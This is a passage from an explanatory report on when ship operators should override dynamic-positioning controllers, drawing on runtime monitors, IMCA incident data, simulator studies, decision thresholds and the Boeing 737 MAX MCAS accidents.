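The backup may also be too weak for the weather. If the wind pushes the example ship with 350 kilonewtons, the backup has only 50 kilonewtons left to stop it. Even a ship lying still would then have to stay about 48 metres from the platform. At 400 kilonewtons, the backup could not stop the ship at any distance. Losing a thruster has much the same effect, so the monitor has to recalculate its limits whenever the wind or the available thrust changes.

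Designers of learned controllers try to build this limit into the switching rule. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a rule that switches to the backup while it still has enough force to correct the machine's tilt. For example, if the largest possible push is 10 newtons and the backup needs 1 newton per degree of tilt, it must take over before the tilt reaches 10 degrees. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also requires the backup to return the machine to normal operation by a deadline. But no switching rule can make a weak backup stronger, so on a ship the only full solution is to leave before the weather becomes too severe for the backup. Crews already do this under the single-fault rule.

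Switching between controllers can disturb the machine. If the monitor returns control as soon as the ship is safe, a faulty main controller may push the ship straight back to the limit, and the two controllers will keep alternating. This wears out equipment and can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) addresses this by keeping the backup in control for a minimum time. The backup should also keep calculating while the main controller is in control, because a DP system that starts afresh needs time to settle.

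Some designs avoid the switch by making the smallest change to each command that keeps the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues say that this gives smooth control but requires more computing. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid back-and-forth changes as a problem with these designs too.

Cautious limits cause needless switches to the backup controller. The example monitor's limit is set for the worst thing the main controller could do, which it almost never does. If the monitor used the actual command instead, and that command would hold the closing speed at half a metre per second, it could wait until the ship was 10.5 metres away before switching. This would prevent many of the needless switches, but the monitor would then depend on an accurate prediction of what the thrusters will do.

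Even rare errors add up, because a monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one check in a million caused a needless switch, the ship would lose its main controller about every 12 days. A lift that stops for no reason does little harm, since people can take the stairs, but a ship that suddenly pulls away may break a hose. A crew that saw this happen a few times would probably look for a way to turn the monitor off, as with false alarms.

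### What is left for the operator

With a good monitor, the operator no longer has to decide within seconds whether the controller has failed. People still have to choose the limits beforehand, decide how much clearance to keep and which connections make a sudden move dangerous, and judge when to stop work. The crew that moved away because heavy rolling was interrupting its position references relied on its own judgement, since a monitor checking only distance and speed would not have triggered the move.

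After a switch, someone may have to decide whether the main controller is fit to use again. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which the backup stays in control until a person has assessed the problem. A person is better suited to this decision than to the original takeover, because the backup is already holding the ship and there may be time to read the alarms. On class 3 ships, IMO's guidelines still require a person to switch to the backup computer, so a monitor that made the switch would take over authority that now belongs to a person.

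The operator also needs a way to override the monitor. If the monitor acts on a false reading and starts to drive a ship off station when nothing is wrong, a crew that can see the platform from the bridge may be the first to notice. But the same override would let a crew turn off a monitor that was working correctly.

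## What incident records show about intervention

Someone who holds any of these four views can find an incident to support it. Counting all the incidents would be fairer. IMCA has collected reports on DP for more than 30 years, but it collects the causes of failures and does not count takeovers. Its records therefore don't show how often operators took over or how those takeovers ended, so they can't settle whether override helps more often than it harms.

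### How IMCA sorts events

Crews and companies file each report under one of three headings in IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025). The form defines a DP incident as an event in which the ship loses its dynamic positioning (DP) capability, for example when a blackout makes it lose position. In an undesired event, the ship loses its redundancy or its DP capability is reduced, as when a partial blackout leaves it in position but unable to withstand another fault. An observation has neither effect but seems worth sharing, such as a wrongly labelled circuit breaker.

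The category an event is recorded under depends on how it ended, which may have little to do with how well people acted. IMCA's *DP Conference Report 2025* (2025) compares two fuel filter changes, made a month apart in similar conditions, with the same poor communication and planning. One went well and was recorded as an observation, while the other caused a blackout and was recorded as an undesired event.

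Each report also gives a main cause and an underlying cause, which IMCA called the "secondary" cause until 2026. IMCA's *DP station keeping reporting scheme* (2026) gives the example of a thruster that fails because of a faulty power module. The main cause is "propulsion and thrusters" and the underlying cause is "electrical". If an engineer had damaged the thruster by mistake, the main cause would presumably be the same, and the mistake would appear only in the underlying cause. A count of main causes therefore tends to understate people's role in incidents.

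### How often the operator is named as the cause

In the longest count, Olubitan and colleagues analysed 1,163 events reported to IMCA from 2000 to 2016. The operator was the main cause of 151, or 13.0%, while position references and thrusters accounted for 20.6% each. The operator's share varied from 5% in 2008 to 27% in 2003. The number of reports fell from 110 in 2000 to 34 in 2004, then rose to 102 in 2008. Much of this fall and rise was probably a change in reporting, because the safety of dynamically positioned ships is unlikely to have changed that much in eight years.

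Incident records list some operator mistakes under headings other than human error. Olubitan and colleagues examined what started 104 thruster-related events from 2012 to 2016. They attributed 12 to human error and 35 to the control system, but those 35 include wrong inputs by dynamic positioning operators. Their human error category covers both wrong procedures and late responses, so it could include both an operator who took over needlessly and one who waited too long.

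The result also depends on who counts as an operator. IMCA's *Station keeping incidents reported for 2001* (2003) covers 97 events, 21 of them serious. The operator was the primary cause of 3 of the serious events, but IMCA added that operator error might be a major part of up to 86% of them, which would be 18 of the 21. The higher figure counts anyone from the system's designer to the person at the DP desk as an "operator", so it doesn't support taking authority away from the person at the desk.

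Goldsmith (2021) counted 144 reports from 104 vessels for 2020 in *Are barriers effective for “loss of automatic DP control?”*. Human factors made up 26% of the secondary causes, behind electrical faults at 41%. The human errors that led to the most events and losses of dynamic positioning (DP) control were decision errors, where someone deliberately chose a way of operating, and action errors, where someone selected the wrong control. In 2024, each type made up 38% of human errors, according to IMCA. Decision errors would include both needless takeovers and deliberate choices to leave a failing controller on.

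Goldsmith is also concerned that a high proportion of events whose main cause was human ended as DP incidents, which might mean that the barriers against human error are weak. A less worrying explanation is that people often don't notice or report mistakes that have no consequences. That alone would make the reported mistakes look unusually harmful.

IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025), published that December, counted 227 reports so far for 2025. Human factors were the main cause in 12 and the secondary cause in 35. Some reports may name a human cause twice, so people appear as a cause in between 35 and 47 reports, or 15% to 21%. IMCA's *Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee* (2026) puts the final total at 260 reports from 177 vessels and describes the annual review as complete but awaiting sign-off. It does not update the human figures, but it reports that external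 factors, mostly interference and other problems with satellite positioning, rose from 1% to 7% of secondary causes. If satellite problems become more common, the operators' share of causes falls even if operators make as many mistakes as before.

### Fewer thrusters, more human error?

Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the likelihood of incidents caused by human error during dynamic positioning*, tried to find the conditions in which an incident is most likely to have a human cause. They took 50 drilling incidents from IMCA's reports for 2011 to 2015 and dropped eight with missing data. Of the remaining 42, nine had a human cause. The researchers tested the weather, the water depth and the ship's equipment settings using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such measurements into a probability. Only the percentage of the ship's thrusters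 that were online improved the prediction:

Z = 7.053 − 0.094 × percentage of thrusters online

probability of a human cause = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

The formula gives a 91% chance that a person caused the incident when half the thrusters are online, 50% when three quarters are, and 9% when all are.

The model classified 37 of the 42 incidents correctly, or 88%. Always answering "not human" would have been correct for 33, or 79%. Tests on two shorter periods were not independent, because the periods overlapped and came from the same 42 incidents.

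A larger problem is that the data contain only incidents, so the formula can estimate how likely it is that a person caused a given incident, but not how likely people are to cause one. Suppose ships running few thrusters and ships running many spend equal time on DP, and human error causes 5 incidents in each group. If other causes add 5 incidents in the first group and 45 in the second, the human share is 50% with few thrusters and 10% with many, even though human error caused the same number of incidents in both. This could easily happen if crews run fewer thrusters in calm weather, when there is less to push a ship off position.

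Sanchez-Varela and colleagues recommend keeping at least half the thrusters online to reduce the risk from human error. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it in the regression, that more thrusters would help an operator who takes manual control after the vessel loses position.

### How operators make sense of an emergency

In *Sensemaking in high-risk situations*, Hurlen, Skjerve and Bye studied how dynamic positioning (DP) operators work out what is happening when a ship does something unexpected. They read incident reports and earlier studies, observed simulator training, interviewed instructors and experienced operators, and used group discussions from a forum of 100 captains.

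They found that operators of dynamic positioning (DP) systems face three main difficulties. Operators spend long periods with little to do and then may have only seconds or minutes to deal with a crisis. Ships can behave in surprising ways when the DP system changes mode. And because emergencies are rare, operators get little practice at understanding them.

In several IMCA reports, an operator switched to manual and was surprised when the thruster commands went to zero, so the supply vessel that touched a platform this way was not an isolated case. A simulator instructor described the opposite mistake. Operators received an alert that the DP system's model was corrupt and that they needed to take manual control. After they acknowledged it, the alert disappeared and the display looked normal, so they carried on as if DP were working while the ship drifted.

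Hurlen and colleagues also list the six DP incidents from 2018 that had human error as their main cause:

- Someone pressed the standby button by accident.
- A log book on the desk changed the DP mode.
- An operator responded wrongly to the loss of a thruster, and the ship drifted off.
- Someone decided too late to change the ship's heading, and it could not hold position.
- People misunderstood a request to move.
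- A rope attached to a hose went under a propeller and parted.

Two of these were accidental overrides, and the wrong response to the lost thruster may have been a deliberate override. The late change of heading was a failure to act in time, and the last two had little to do with override. IMCA's total of six human errors cannot show whether operators intervene too much or too little.

Choosing a single main cause for an incident may be misleading. Hurlen and colleagues cite a study of nine drive-off accidents and incidents on the Norwegian continental shelf, seven of which combined technical, human and organisational failures.

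### Could the controller have held position?

Cause counts also leave out rescues. The *Bibby Topaz* lost position because its data network jammed, so the main cause would be recorded as technical however well or badly its officers steered afterwards. A takeover that causes an incident, however, is recorded as a human cause. Two fleets could therefore report the same number of human errors even if one fleet's operators had saved a hundred ships and the other's had saved none.

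To judge an intervention, one needs to know whether the controller could have held position if left alone, and whether the operator took over. Together these give four possibilities:

| | Operator took over | Operator left the controller on |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller could have held position** | Needless takeover, which may do harm | Correct decision to wait |
| **Controller could not have held position** | Possible rescue | Missed chance of a rescue |

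IMCA (2024) describes a supply vessel working beside a pipelayer. Alarms indicated that the supply vessel was outside its operating limits, but nobody stopped the job. Gusts of about 40 knots then made the pipelayer's thrusters work harder, and their wash pushed the supply vessel off position. One of the supply vessel's own thrusters also failed, which contributed to the loss of position.

IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/22* (2022) describes a vessel making a 25-metre move in step with another ship. The vessel failed to stop at its target and its thrusters began to speed up, so the operator turned off automatic control of surge. The vessel overshot by 7 metres.

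| Case | Could the controller have held position? | Did the operator take over? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply vessel with a failed thruster beside a platform | Yes | Yes | It lost thrust and touched the platform |
| Vessel whose crew kept restarting a failed thruster | Yes | No takeover reported | It held position on two thrusters |
| *Bibby Topaz* | No | Yes | Its officers regained control and headed back |
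| Supply vessel beside the pipelayer | No | Not in time | It was forced off position |
| Supply vessel hit by a train of waves | Not at that moment | Yes | The operator drove it clear |
| Vessel on the 25-metre move | Unclear | Yes, for surge | It overshot by 7 metres |

The last two incidents are harder to classify. The vessel hit by waves had lost all its references, but its controller would probably have recovered after 30 seconds, so whether it "could have held position" depends on how far the ship could safely move in that time. On the 25-metre move, the thrusters may have been speeding up to brake the vessel, in which case the operator interrupted a recovery, or they may have been pushing it further past the target. The crew repeated the move and got a similar overshoot, but this helps us tell which happened only if we know whether the operator intervened again.

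Incident records hardly ever include correct decisions to wait, because an operator who considers an alarm and rightly leaves dynamic positioning on usually has nothing to report. Such decisions may be very common. One crew that kept restarting a thruster had an event to report only because the last attempt caused a partial blackout.

IMCA's form does not collect enough information to fill in the table. Reporters give how far the ship moved out of control and how long it took to regain control. They also say whether the senior operator or master took control, but that could mean relieving a colleague at the desk rather than overriding DP. No question covers whether DP would have held position, so someone has to judge that from the written account.

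### Takeovers that nobody reports

IMCA has long believed that many events go unreported. According to OEDigital's *DP incidents still under-reported*, IMCA received 71 reports from 54 vessels for 2014, an average of 1.31 per vessel, and argued that there would be far more reports if the whole fleet reported at that rate. But the average counts only vessels that sent a report, so it can't fall below one. The other vessels may have had nothing to report, which weakens the argument.

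IMCA is probably still right. It received reports from 169 vessels in 2024, three times as many as in 2014, but the average number of reports per vessel hardly changed. More owners may have started to report, although growth in the fleet could also explain some of the increase. IMCA encourages owners to report, and its *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2025) mentions certificates for the 56 companies that took part in 2024.

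Helpful takeovers probably go unreported more often than harmful ones, which distorts the comparison between them. After a helpful takeover the ship is often safe and undamaged, while a harmful one may leave a dented ship and an angry customer. Suppose operators take over 100 times, and 80 of those takeovers help while 20 do harm. If companies report 10% of the helpful takeovers and 90% of the harmful ones, the records will contain 8 helpful takeovers and 18 harmful ones. A reader would conclude that takeovers do harm more than twice as often as they help, when in fact they help four times as often as they do harm.

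The distortion follows a simple rule:

reported ratio of helpful to harmful = true ratio × (reporting rate for helpful ÷ reporting rate for harmful)

In the example, 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.44, which is 8 divided by 18.

The bias could also run the other way, if companies like to share their successes and keep their mistakes quiet. Suppose 10 of the 100 takeovers helped and 90 did harm, and companies reported 80% of the helpful ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The records would again contain 8 helpful takeovers and 18 harmful ones. The same records could come from operators who are usually right or from operators who are nearly always wrong. Collecting more reports would not help distinguish the two cases unless someone also found out the reporting rates.

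Serious harm is hard to conceal because regulators investigate it. The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, published *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025) after a dynamically positioned drillship had to make two emergency disconnections, both of which caused pollution. Using the wrong control panel had contributed to a blackout. Regulators have much less reason to issue an alert when a crew prevents a blackout by using the right panel.

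### Data that could answer the question

As a first step, ships could automatically log every takeover, whether deliberate or accidental and however it ended. Much of the information already exists, since IMCA lets crews attach printouts of the DP history and alarms to their reports. A useful log would include the ship's position and speed, the wind, the active alarms, and the thruster commands before and after the change. Because the log would not depend on anyone's willingness to report, it would remove the bias in the example.

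It would also supply the total number of takeovers. The nearest figure in Hurlen and colleagues' paper is time on DP. In 2018, 100 vessels recorded 238,301 hours and 147 events, or about one event every 1,600 hours. The paper also gives 2,977 to 3,911 hours between events for 2015 to 2018, which does not match these totals and may rest on a narrower definition. Hours on DP can be used to calculate how often events happen, but not how often operators took over.

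Even a complete log would not show what the controller would have done if left on. Engineers could estimate that by replaying each takeover in a simulator, starting the ship at the recorded position and speed, applying the same wind and fault, and leaving DP in control. They would have to repeat the run with many different wave sequences, because nobody knows exactly which waves would have come next. If the ship stayed within its limits in 170 of 200 runs, the estimated chance that the controller would have held position would be 85%.

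The simulator would also need to produce new sensor readings, because the simulated ship would soon be somewhere the real ship never went. The hardest part would be reproducing a fault that nobody understood. Before the *Bibby Topaz* investigation, engineers might have built a simulator in which the data network always worked. In that simulator, the controller would have held position, and the officers' takeover would have looked like a mistake.

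To find out whether operators take over too rarely, researchers would also have to replay serious alarms after which the operator left DP on, and simulate a takeover. They would need a realistic estimate of how quickly and how well a person would steer the ship, which they could get by testing operators in a training simulator. The tests would need to include faults that the controller can handle alone, or operators would learn that taking over is always the right answer.

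## Whether operators must identify the fault before they act

The interviews by Øvergård and colleagues showed that operators can rescue a ship without diagnosing the fault, often by following a set procedure. A procedure such as withdrawing the ship suits many different faults. But an operator who stops one thruster or drops one position reference has to pick the right one, because a wrong choice removes one that was working.

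### Stopping the wrong thruster

Bogachenko and Pipchenko (2021), in *Monitoring and Identification of DP Operators Behavioural Traits and Common Errors*, analysed 148 exercises on a full bridge simulator, four by each of 37 groups of two or three participants. All participants had passed an introductory DP course and had some experience of DP at sea.

In the first exercise, each group brought a ship to about 30 metres from an oil platform. The instructor then created a 10% difference between the command to one thruster and its response. Nobody noticed. The instructor widened the gap until the DP system raised an alarm, and every group called the engine room, although the right response was to deselect the thruster from DP. Finally, the thruster went to full power. All the participants had been taught to press its emergency stop, but in 92% of cases they called the engine room and then deselected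 the thruster from DP, which left it running.

The instructors explained the mistake, and the next day a different thruster went out of control. This time 98% of participants pressed an emergency stop, but 12% stopped a healthy thruster and left the faulty one running. The 98% includes those 12%, so perhaps 86% stopped the right one.

In the third exercise, the instructor made the position references jump by 8 metres while the ship was approaching another vessel. The DP computer accepted the false position and used all available thrust to return the ship to its target position. The participants saw a thruster at full load, and 72% pressed the emergency stop, although no thruster had failed and this one was following the computer's commands.

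The participants had learned to connect full power with a runaway thruster, but a false position can also produce full power. An operator has to compare the thruster's output with its command to tell the two apart. Suppose, for illustration, that full power appears in 95% of runaway thrusters and 90% of position jumps. An operator who thought the two faults equally likely before seeing full power would then put the chance of a runaway at 51%. If output and command disagree in 95% of runaways and 2% of jumps, also seeing a disagreement would raise the chance to 98%.

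Before the last exercise, the instructors handed out a flowchart for recognising thruster faults. The exercise included all the earlier failures, and 95% succeeded. But no control group repeated the exercise without the flowchart, so practice and the debriefings may explain much of the improvement.

The fixed order also affects the third result, because people who had met a runaway thruster in both earlier exercises had good reason to expect another. The 72% therefore probably overstates how often they would make this mistake at sea. Some of the percentages may also be of individuals rather than groups, since 92% and 95% match 34 and 35 of the 37 groups, but no whole number of groups gives 98%, 12% or 72%.

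Bogachenko and Pipchenko also do not report whether stopping the healthy thruster made anything worse. The thrusters were pushing the ship to the wrong place, so stopping one might have slowed it for a moment. But the computer would then have shared the work among the others, leaving the operator one thruster fewer for a manual escape. If the ship had been 30 metres from the other vessel and the jump had sent it closer, DP would have driven it toward a stop 22 metres away. Leaving DP on might have been safer than hurriedly stopping a thruster, but the best response was probably to remove the false references or, if they had all jumped, to switch to the joystick.

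Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that training people on one failure signature can lead them to override the system needlessly when another fault looks similar. A course that teaches the emergency stop should therefore also include cases where thrusters run at full power for a good reason.

### How sure an operator needs to be

An operator who doesn't know what has failed can still ask how likely it is that the controller is wrong and what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the controller is wrong. B is the loss that a takeover avoids if the controller is wrong, and C is the loss that a takeover adds if the controller is right. On average, taking over saves pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

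p > C / (B + C)

If the two losses are equal, the operator should take over when p exceeds 0.5. If B is four times C, the threshold falls to 0.2.

C is high for a ship on the weather side of a platform if its thrust drops to zero in manual mode. Crews may not know whether their own ship does this. Many event reports came from people who did not know the effects of switching to local or manual control, so IMCA's *Auto/manual* (2025) sets out a drill in which crews switch thrusters, engines and pumps to those modes in open water and watch what happens.

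Evidence changes p. Its strength is the evidence ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is when the controller is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × evidence ratio

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose that before looking at the alarms, an operator puts the chance that the controller is wrong at 0.3. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. A familiar failure signature might have a ratio of 10, a vague set of alarms 1.5, and alarms that are equally common either way 1.

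| Evidence ratio | Chance the controller is wrong | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | Take over | Take over |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | Leave it on | Take over |
| 1 | 0.30 | Leave it on | Take over |

If the threshold is 0.2, the operator should take over in every row, even when the alarms provide no information. If it is 0.5, the operator should take over only for the familiar signature. Further diagnosis helps the operator decide only if it could move p across the threshold.

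*Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?* (Fiander, 2024) describes a takeover that this rule helps to judge. A shuttle tanker was loading oil from a floating production unit when a software fault made it creep closer than the normal 70 metres. There were alarms, but none identified a software fault, and the crew did not know why the ship was moving. At 45 metres the DP system ordered full astern. When the tanker had backed away to 70 metres, the system ordered full ahead. The crew feared a drive-off into the unit, so they switched to manual and moved clear.

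The DP system may have ordered full ahead only to brake the tanker's backward movement. The takeover was still reasonable. A collision would have been far worse than an interrupted loading, so B was much larger than C and a modest suspicion was enough to justify taking over.

The rule oversimplifies the decision. It offers two choices, but a real operator might also move the ship away under DP, which can be safe whether or not something is wrong. B also shrinks with delay, because a takeover that comes too late can only soften the collision. The starting figure of 0.3 is invented, and a real one can't be estimated from incident records because they leave out most correct decisions to wait.

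### Several alerts from one sensor

Alarms in a flood count as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent, meaning that, for a given state of the controller, one alarm does not make another more likely. Ten independent alarms with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise p from 0.30 to 0.96. If a single event always sets off all ten together, the other nine add no information, so the combined ratio is still 1.5 and p rises only to 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, an operator who counted these ten alarms separately would take over when the evidence favoured leaving the controller on.

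The pattern in a group of alarms can still be informative, as with the dead switchboard in the first section, but the operator has to judge one ratio for the whole group.

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off several alerts at once. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had expected pilots to respond to such a fault. It reports that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the first aircraft and 59 degrees higher on the second. A program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by moving the stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the false reading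 continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

The same reading also set off alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column. These warnings were not independent evidence of several faults.

Boeing tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots could feel the extra force on the column and see the trim wheel turning, but they got none of the other alerts because Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. Partly because of this assumption, it rated the hazard "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

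Pilots could use the cutout switches without tracing the fault to the sensor. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain set the switches to cutout. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost at once. He then knew which system to disconnect, though not why it was trimming nose-down. He cut it out again, and the crew finished the flight with manual trim.

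After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft took off again with the same difference between its sensors. Its next crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The earlier crew had saved their flight without diagnosing the fault, but somebody needed to find the cause before the aircraft flew again.

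The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic movement and seem to have used them shortly after. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have reconnected the electric trim, and another automatic movement pushed the nose down. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser but did not undo its earlier movements, so a takeover that would have worked early was harder to complete later.

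The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations include testing assumptions about those responses with all the alerts a fault would produce, and developing displays that direct pilots to the most important action. The findings rest on preliminary accident reports, and Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report also did not compare crews with and without the extra alerts, so it can't show how much difference they made. Its criticism of Boeing's test is still convincing, because the test left out the part of the emergency most likely to confuse people.

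### How long a drive-off leaves to decide

The time available for diagnosis depends on how fast the ship is accelerating and how well it can brake. Suppose a ship starts from rest at distance d from a platform, and faulty thrust accelerates it towards the platform at a. After t seconds the operator applies thrust that slows it at b. By then the ship has travelled ½at² and reached a speed of at, so it needs another (at)² / (2b) to stop. To stop in time:

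½at² + (at)² / (2b) ≤ d

which gives

t ≤ √(2d / (a(1 + a/b)))

For a separation of 30 metres, with a and b both 0.05 metres per second squared, the limit is about 24 seconds. The ship covers 15 metres before braking and 15 while braking. If the operator does nothing, it hits the platform after about 35 seconds.

The braking thrust must take effect within the 24 seconds. If the first alarm came after 10 seconds and the thrusters took 5 seconds to respond, the operator would have about 9 seconds to understand the problem and choose an action. If the ship could brake only half as hard, the limit would fall to 20 seconds and the operator's time to 5.

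Vinnem and Liyanage (2008), in *Human-Technical Interface of Collision Risk Under Dynamic Conditions*, examined collision risk between shuttle tankers and floating production units. Fiander reproduces their figures for five real drive-offs:

| Starting separation (m) | Operator acted after (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30 | No collision |
| 70 | Probably 40 | No collision |
| 80 | 50 | Collision at 130 s |
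| 70 | 80 | Collision at 140 s |
| 75 | 100 | Collision at 120 s |

All the operators who acted within about 40 seconds avoided a collision, and none of those who took 50 seconds or more did. Five cases are too few to fix the limit precisely, and one of the times is uncertain. The operator who acted after 50 seconds still had 80 seconds before the collision, so the response may have been too weak or the wrong one, as well as late.

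Fiander, a ship's captain, tried a drive-off in a simulator from 72 metres. With no response, the tanker hit the production unit after 160 seconds. At constant acceleration, and with equally strong braking, the formula would allow 113 seconds to react. When he waited 106 seconds and then steered round the unit with full rudder and thrusters, he had a near miss. (He gives the tanker's speeds as 0.7 and 0.9 knots, but it covered the last 45 metres in 54 seconds, so these were probably metres per second.)

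He also knew beforehand what would fail and what he would do about it, which an operator at sea would not know. Real tankers may also leave less time than his simulation did. The last tanker in the table covered 75 metres in 120 seconds, even though its operator acted 20 seconds before the collision.

Alarms may arrive too slowly to form a pattern that helps identify the fault. Fiander reports that in simulated drive-offs, the first DP alarm came after 9 to 12 seconds. On one simulated tanker, 12 alarms sounded in the 2 minutes 44 seconds between the failure and the collision. If they were evenly spaced after the first, the operator would have had about three by 40 seconds. Some tankers have a dedicated drive-off alarm, but it can also sound when the position references jump even though the ship has not moved.

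Even when an operator has correctly identified the fault, the right response can depend on how much room the ship has. If a main propeller fails at full ahead, stopping it could be the best response 70 metres from a production unit but a mistake at 40 metres. With enough room, the operator can stop the propeller and brake with the other thrusters. With less room, the operator can try to turn the bow away while stopping the ship. When there is too little room to stop, Fiander's last option is to keep the failed propeller running and steer past the unit.

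A quick check may still be worth the delay, and extending the rule for takeovers shows when. Suppose p is 0.39, a successful takeover avoids a £4 million loss, and a needless one costs £1 million. Taking over at once saves £0.95 million on average. A perfect check would prevent all the needless takeovers and raise the average saving to £1.56 million, provided it didn't delay the necessary ones. If the check took so long that more than about 39% of the necessary takeovers failed, the operator would do better to skip it. Comparing a thruster's output with its command may take a few seconds and be worthwhile. A call to the engine room probably wouldn't be worthwhile when the limit is 24 seconds.

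More distance gives the operator more time, but the time grows only with the square root of the distance. Fiander says that tankers in Brazil may load from up to 150 metres, compared with 70 to 80 metres in Canada and the North Sea. Doubling the distance from 75 to 150 metres gives 41% more time.

### Two collisions without an equipment fault

Katakura, Saito and Takemoto (2025), in *The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training*, tested nine Japanese operators with between eight months' and nine years' experience of dynamic positioning. Each had about an hour to get used to the simulator, then did four tasks in the same order, with a checklist to help them decide what to do. In one task a stern thruster failed during an approach to an offshore structure, and in another both satellite receivers failed. All nine operators avoided a collision in both tasks. The faults were fairly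 easy to recognise, since the thruster stopped working instead of running out of control, and the false positions turned red and set off an alarm.

Two operators hit the structure in a different task, where no equipment had failed. They had to hold the ship about 50 metres from it while the wind rose, gusting to 10 metres per second. According to Katakura and colleagues, both switched to the joystick late and pulled it backwards when they should have pushed it forwards and to the right.

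One of the two operators who collided had only eight months' experience and no formal training. The other was a captain with three years' experience of dynamic positioning (DP), who had taken a basic course and dealt with real emergencies, including a main thruster he could not control. The researchers note that he had never operated a DP system alone and had taken the course some years before. With only two collisions among nine people, explanations are easy to find afterwards but cannot be tested. The operator with nine years' experience kept closest to his target in the gusts, but he was among five who failed to hold position for about ten minutes.

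Only one operator used the capability plot, a screen that estimates how much wind the ship can withstand. The others might have left sooner if they had used it, although six of them avoided a collision without it. Even if the two who hit the structure had recognised the cause, they would still have had to move the joystick the right way. Practice at steering by hand may therefore prevent some collisions that better diagnosis would not.

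### Procedures that start with the symptoms

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plants moved away from procedures that depended on diagnosis. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers previously had to identify the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. Even when they identified it correctly, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they called for was not working. In a 1982 letter, the US nuclear regulator required companies operating or seeking to operate reactors to upgrade their emergency procedures, among other changes (NRC, 1982).

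The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) calls the older kind of emergency procedure "event-oriented". Engineers wrote a procedure for each accident in the plant's safety report, and operators had to work out which accident they were facing. The procedures could fail if operators chose the wrong accident. They could also fail when several things went wrong together, because the safety reports mostly covered single starting events.

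The agency describes three alternatives that let operators begin without knowing the sequence of failures that led to the emergency. A symptom-oriented procedure links an abnormal reading directly to an action that brings it back within limits. A function-oriented procedure combines the readings for one safety function, such as removing heat, and gives steps for restoring that function. A state-oriented procedure combines the readings for all the safety functions to define the condition of the whole plant.

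DP crews already use simple symptom-based rules, such as disconnecting from the well at the red watch circle. But the reading "ship moving away from target" isn't enough to decide what to do with the thrusters, because a drive-off and a drift-off call for opposite responses. A state-oriented procedure could separate these cases by combining the ship's movement with what its thrusters are doing. A rough version might look like this:

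| What the operator sees | First response |
|---|---|
| One thruster is pushing harder than its command | Stop that thruster |
| The thrusters match their commands but are pushing the ship the wrong way | Take the joystick, then look for a false position reference |
| The thrusters are pushing against the movement but are too weak | Keep the thrust on, add any available thrusters and stop the work |
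| The ship is moving and the thrusters are doing almost nothing | Take the joystick or the levers |

This still requires some diagnosis, but only enough to choose an action. The second row covers a faulty receiver, a software error and a bad model of the ship, so the operator doesn't need to tell them apart. The table also depends on readings that could be false. Fiander advises operators to check the thrust shown on the DP screen against the thruster control panel, since the thrust signal can fail. A crew would need to test such a table on its own ship, because changing mode has different effects on different ships.

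The IAEA suggests using both kinds of procedure, with general actions first and a more specific recovery once the diagnosis is good enough. It favors keeping event-based procedures because they give the most suitable response when operators have identified the event correctly. The two kinds can conflict, so the plant has to decide which takes priority. In one country, operators followed the event-based procedure while a technical advisor watched the state of the whole plant and could order them to abandon the procedure. On a ship, one officer could watch the distance to the platform while another investigated the alarms. But during a tanker drive-off, the other officer may already be busy disconnecting the hose and calling the production unit.

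The agency's document explains why plants changed their procedures, but it does not measure whether operators then made fewer mistakes. Reactors also have protection systems that act automatically when important readings pass their limits, and the operators' first task is to check that those systems have worked. An operator 30 metres from a platform, however, may have to take the first action, and a written procedure will help only if the operator has practised it enough to remember it.

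## How learned controllers fail, and whether the failure can be detected

A procedure that starts with symptoms should also work for a learned controller, because the operator doesn't need to know why the thrusters are pushing the wrong way. But the symptom appears only after the ship has moved, and by then much of the available time may be gone. An earlier warning would have to come from a program that monitors the controller. The signs that program can look for depend on how engineers build the controller.

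### Training a network to hold position

Most learned controllers for station keeping are trained with reinforcement learning, the scored practice in a simulator described in the first section. The score is called the reward.

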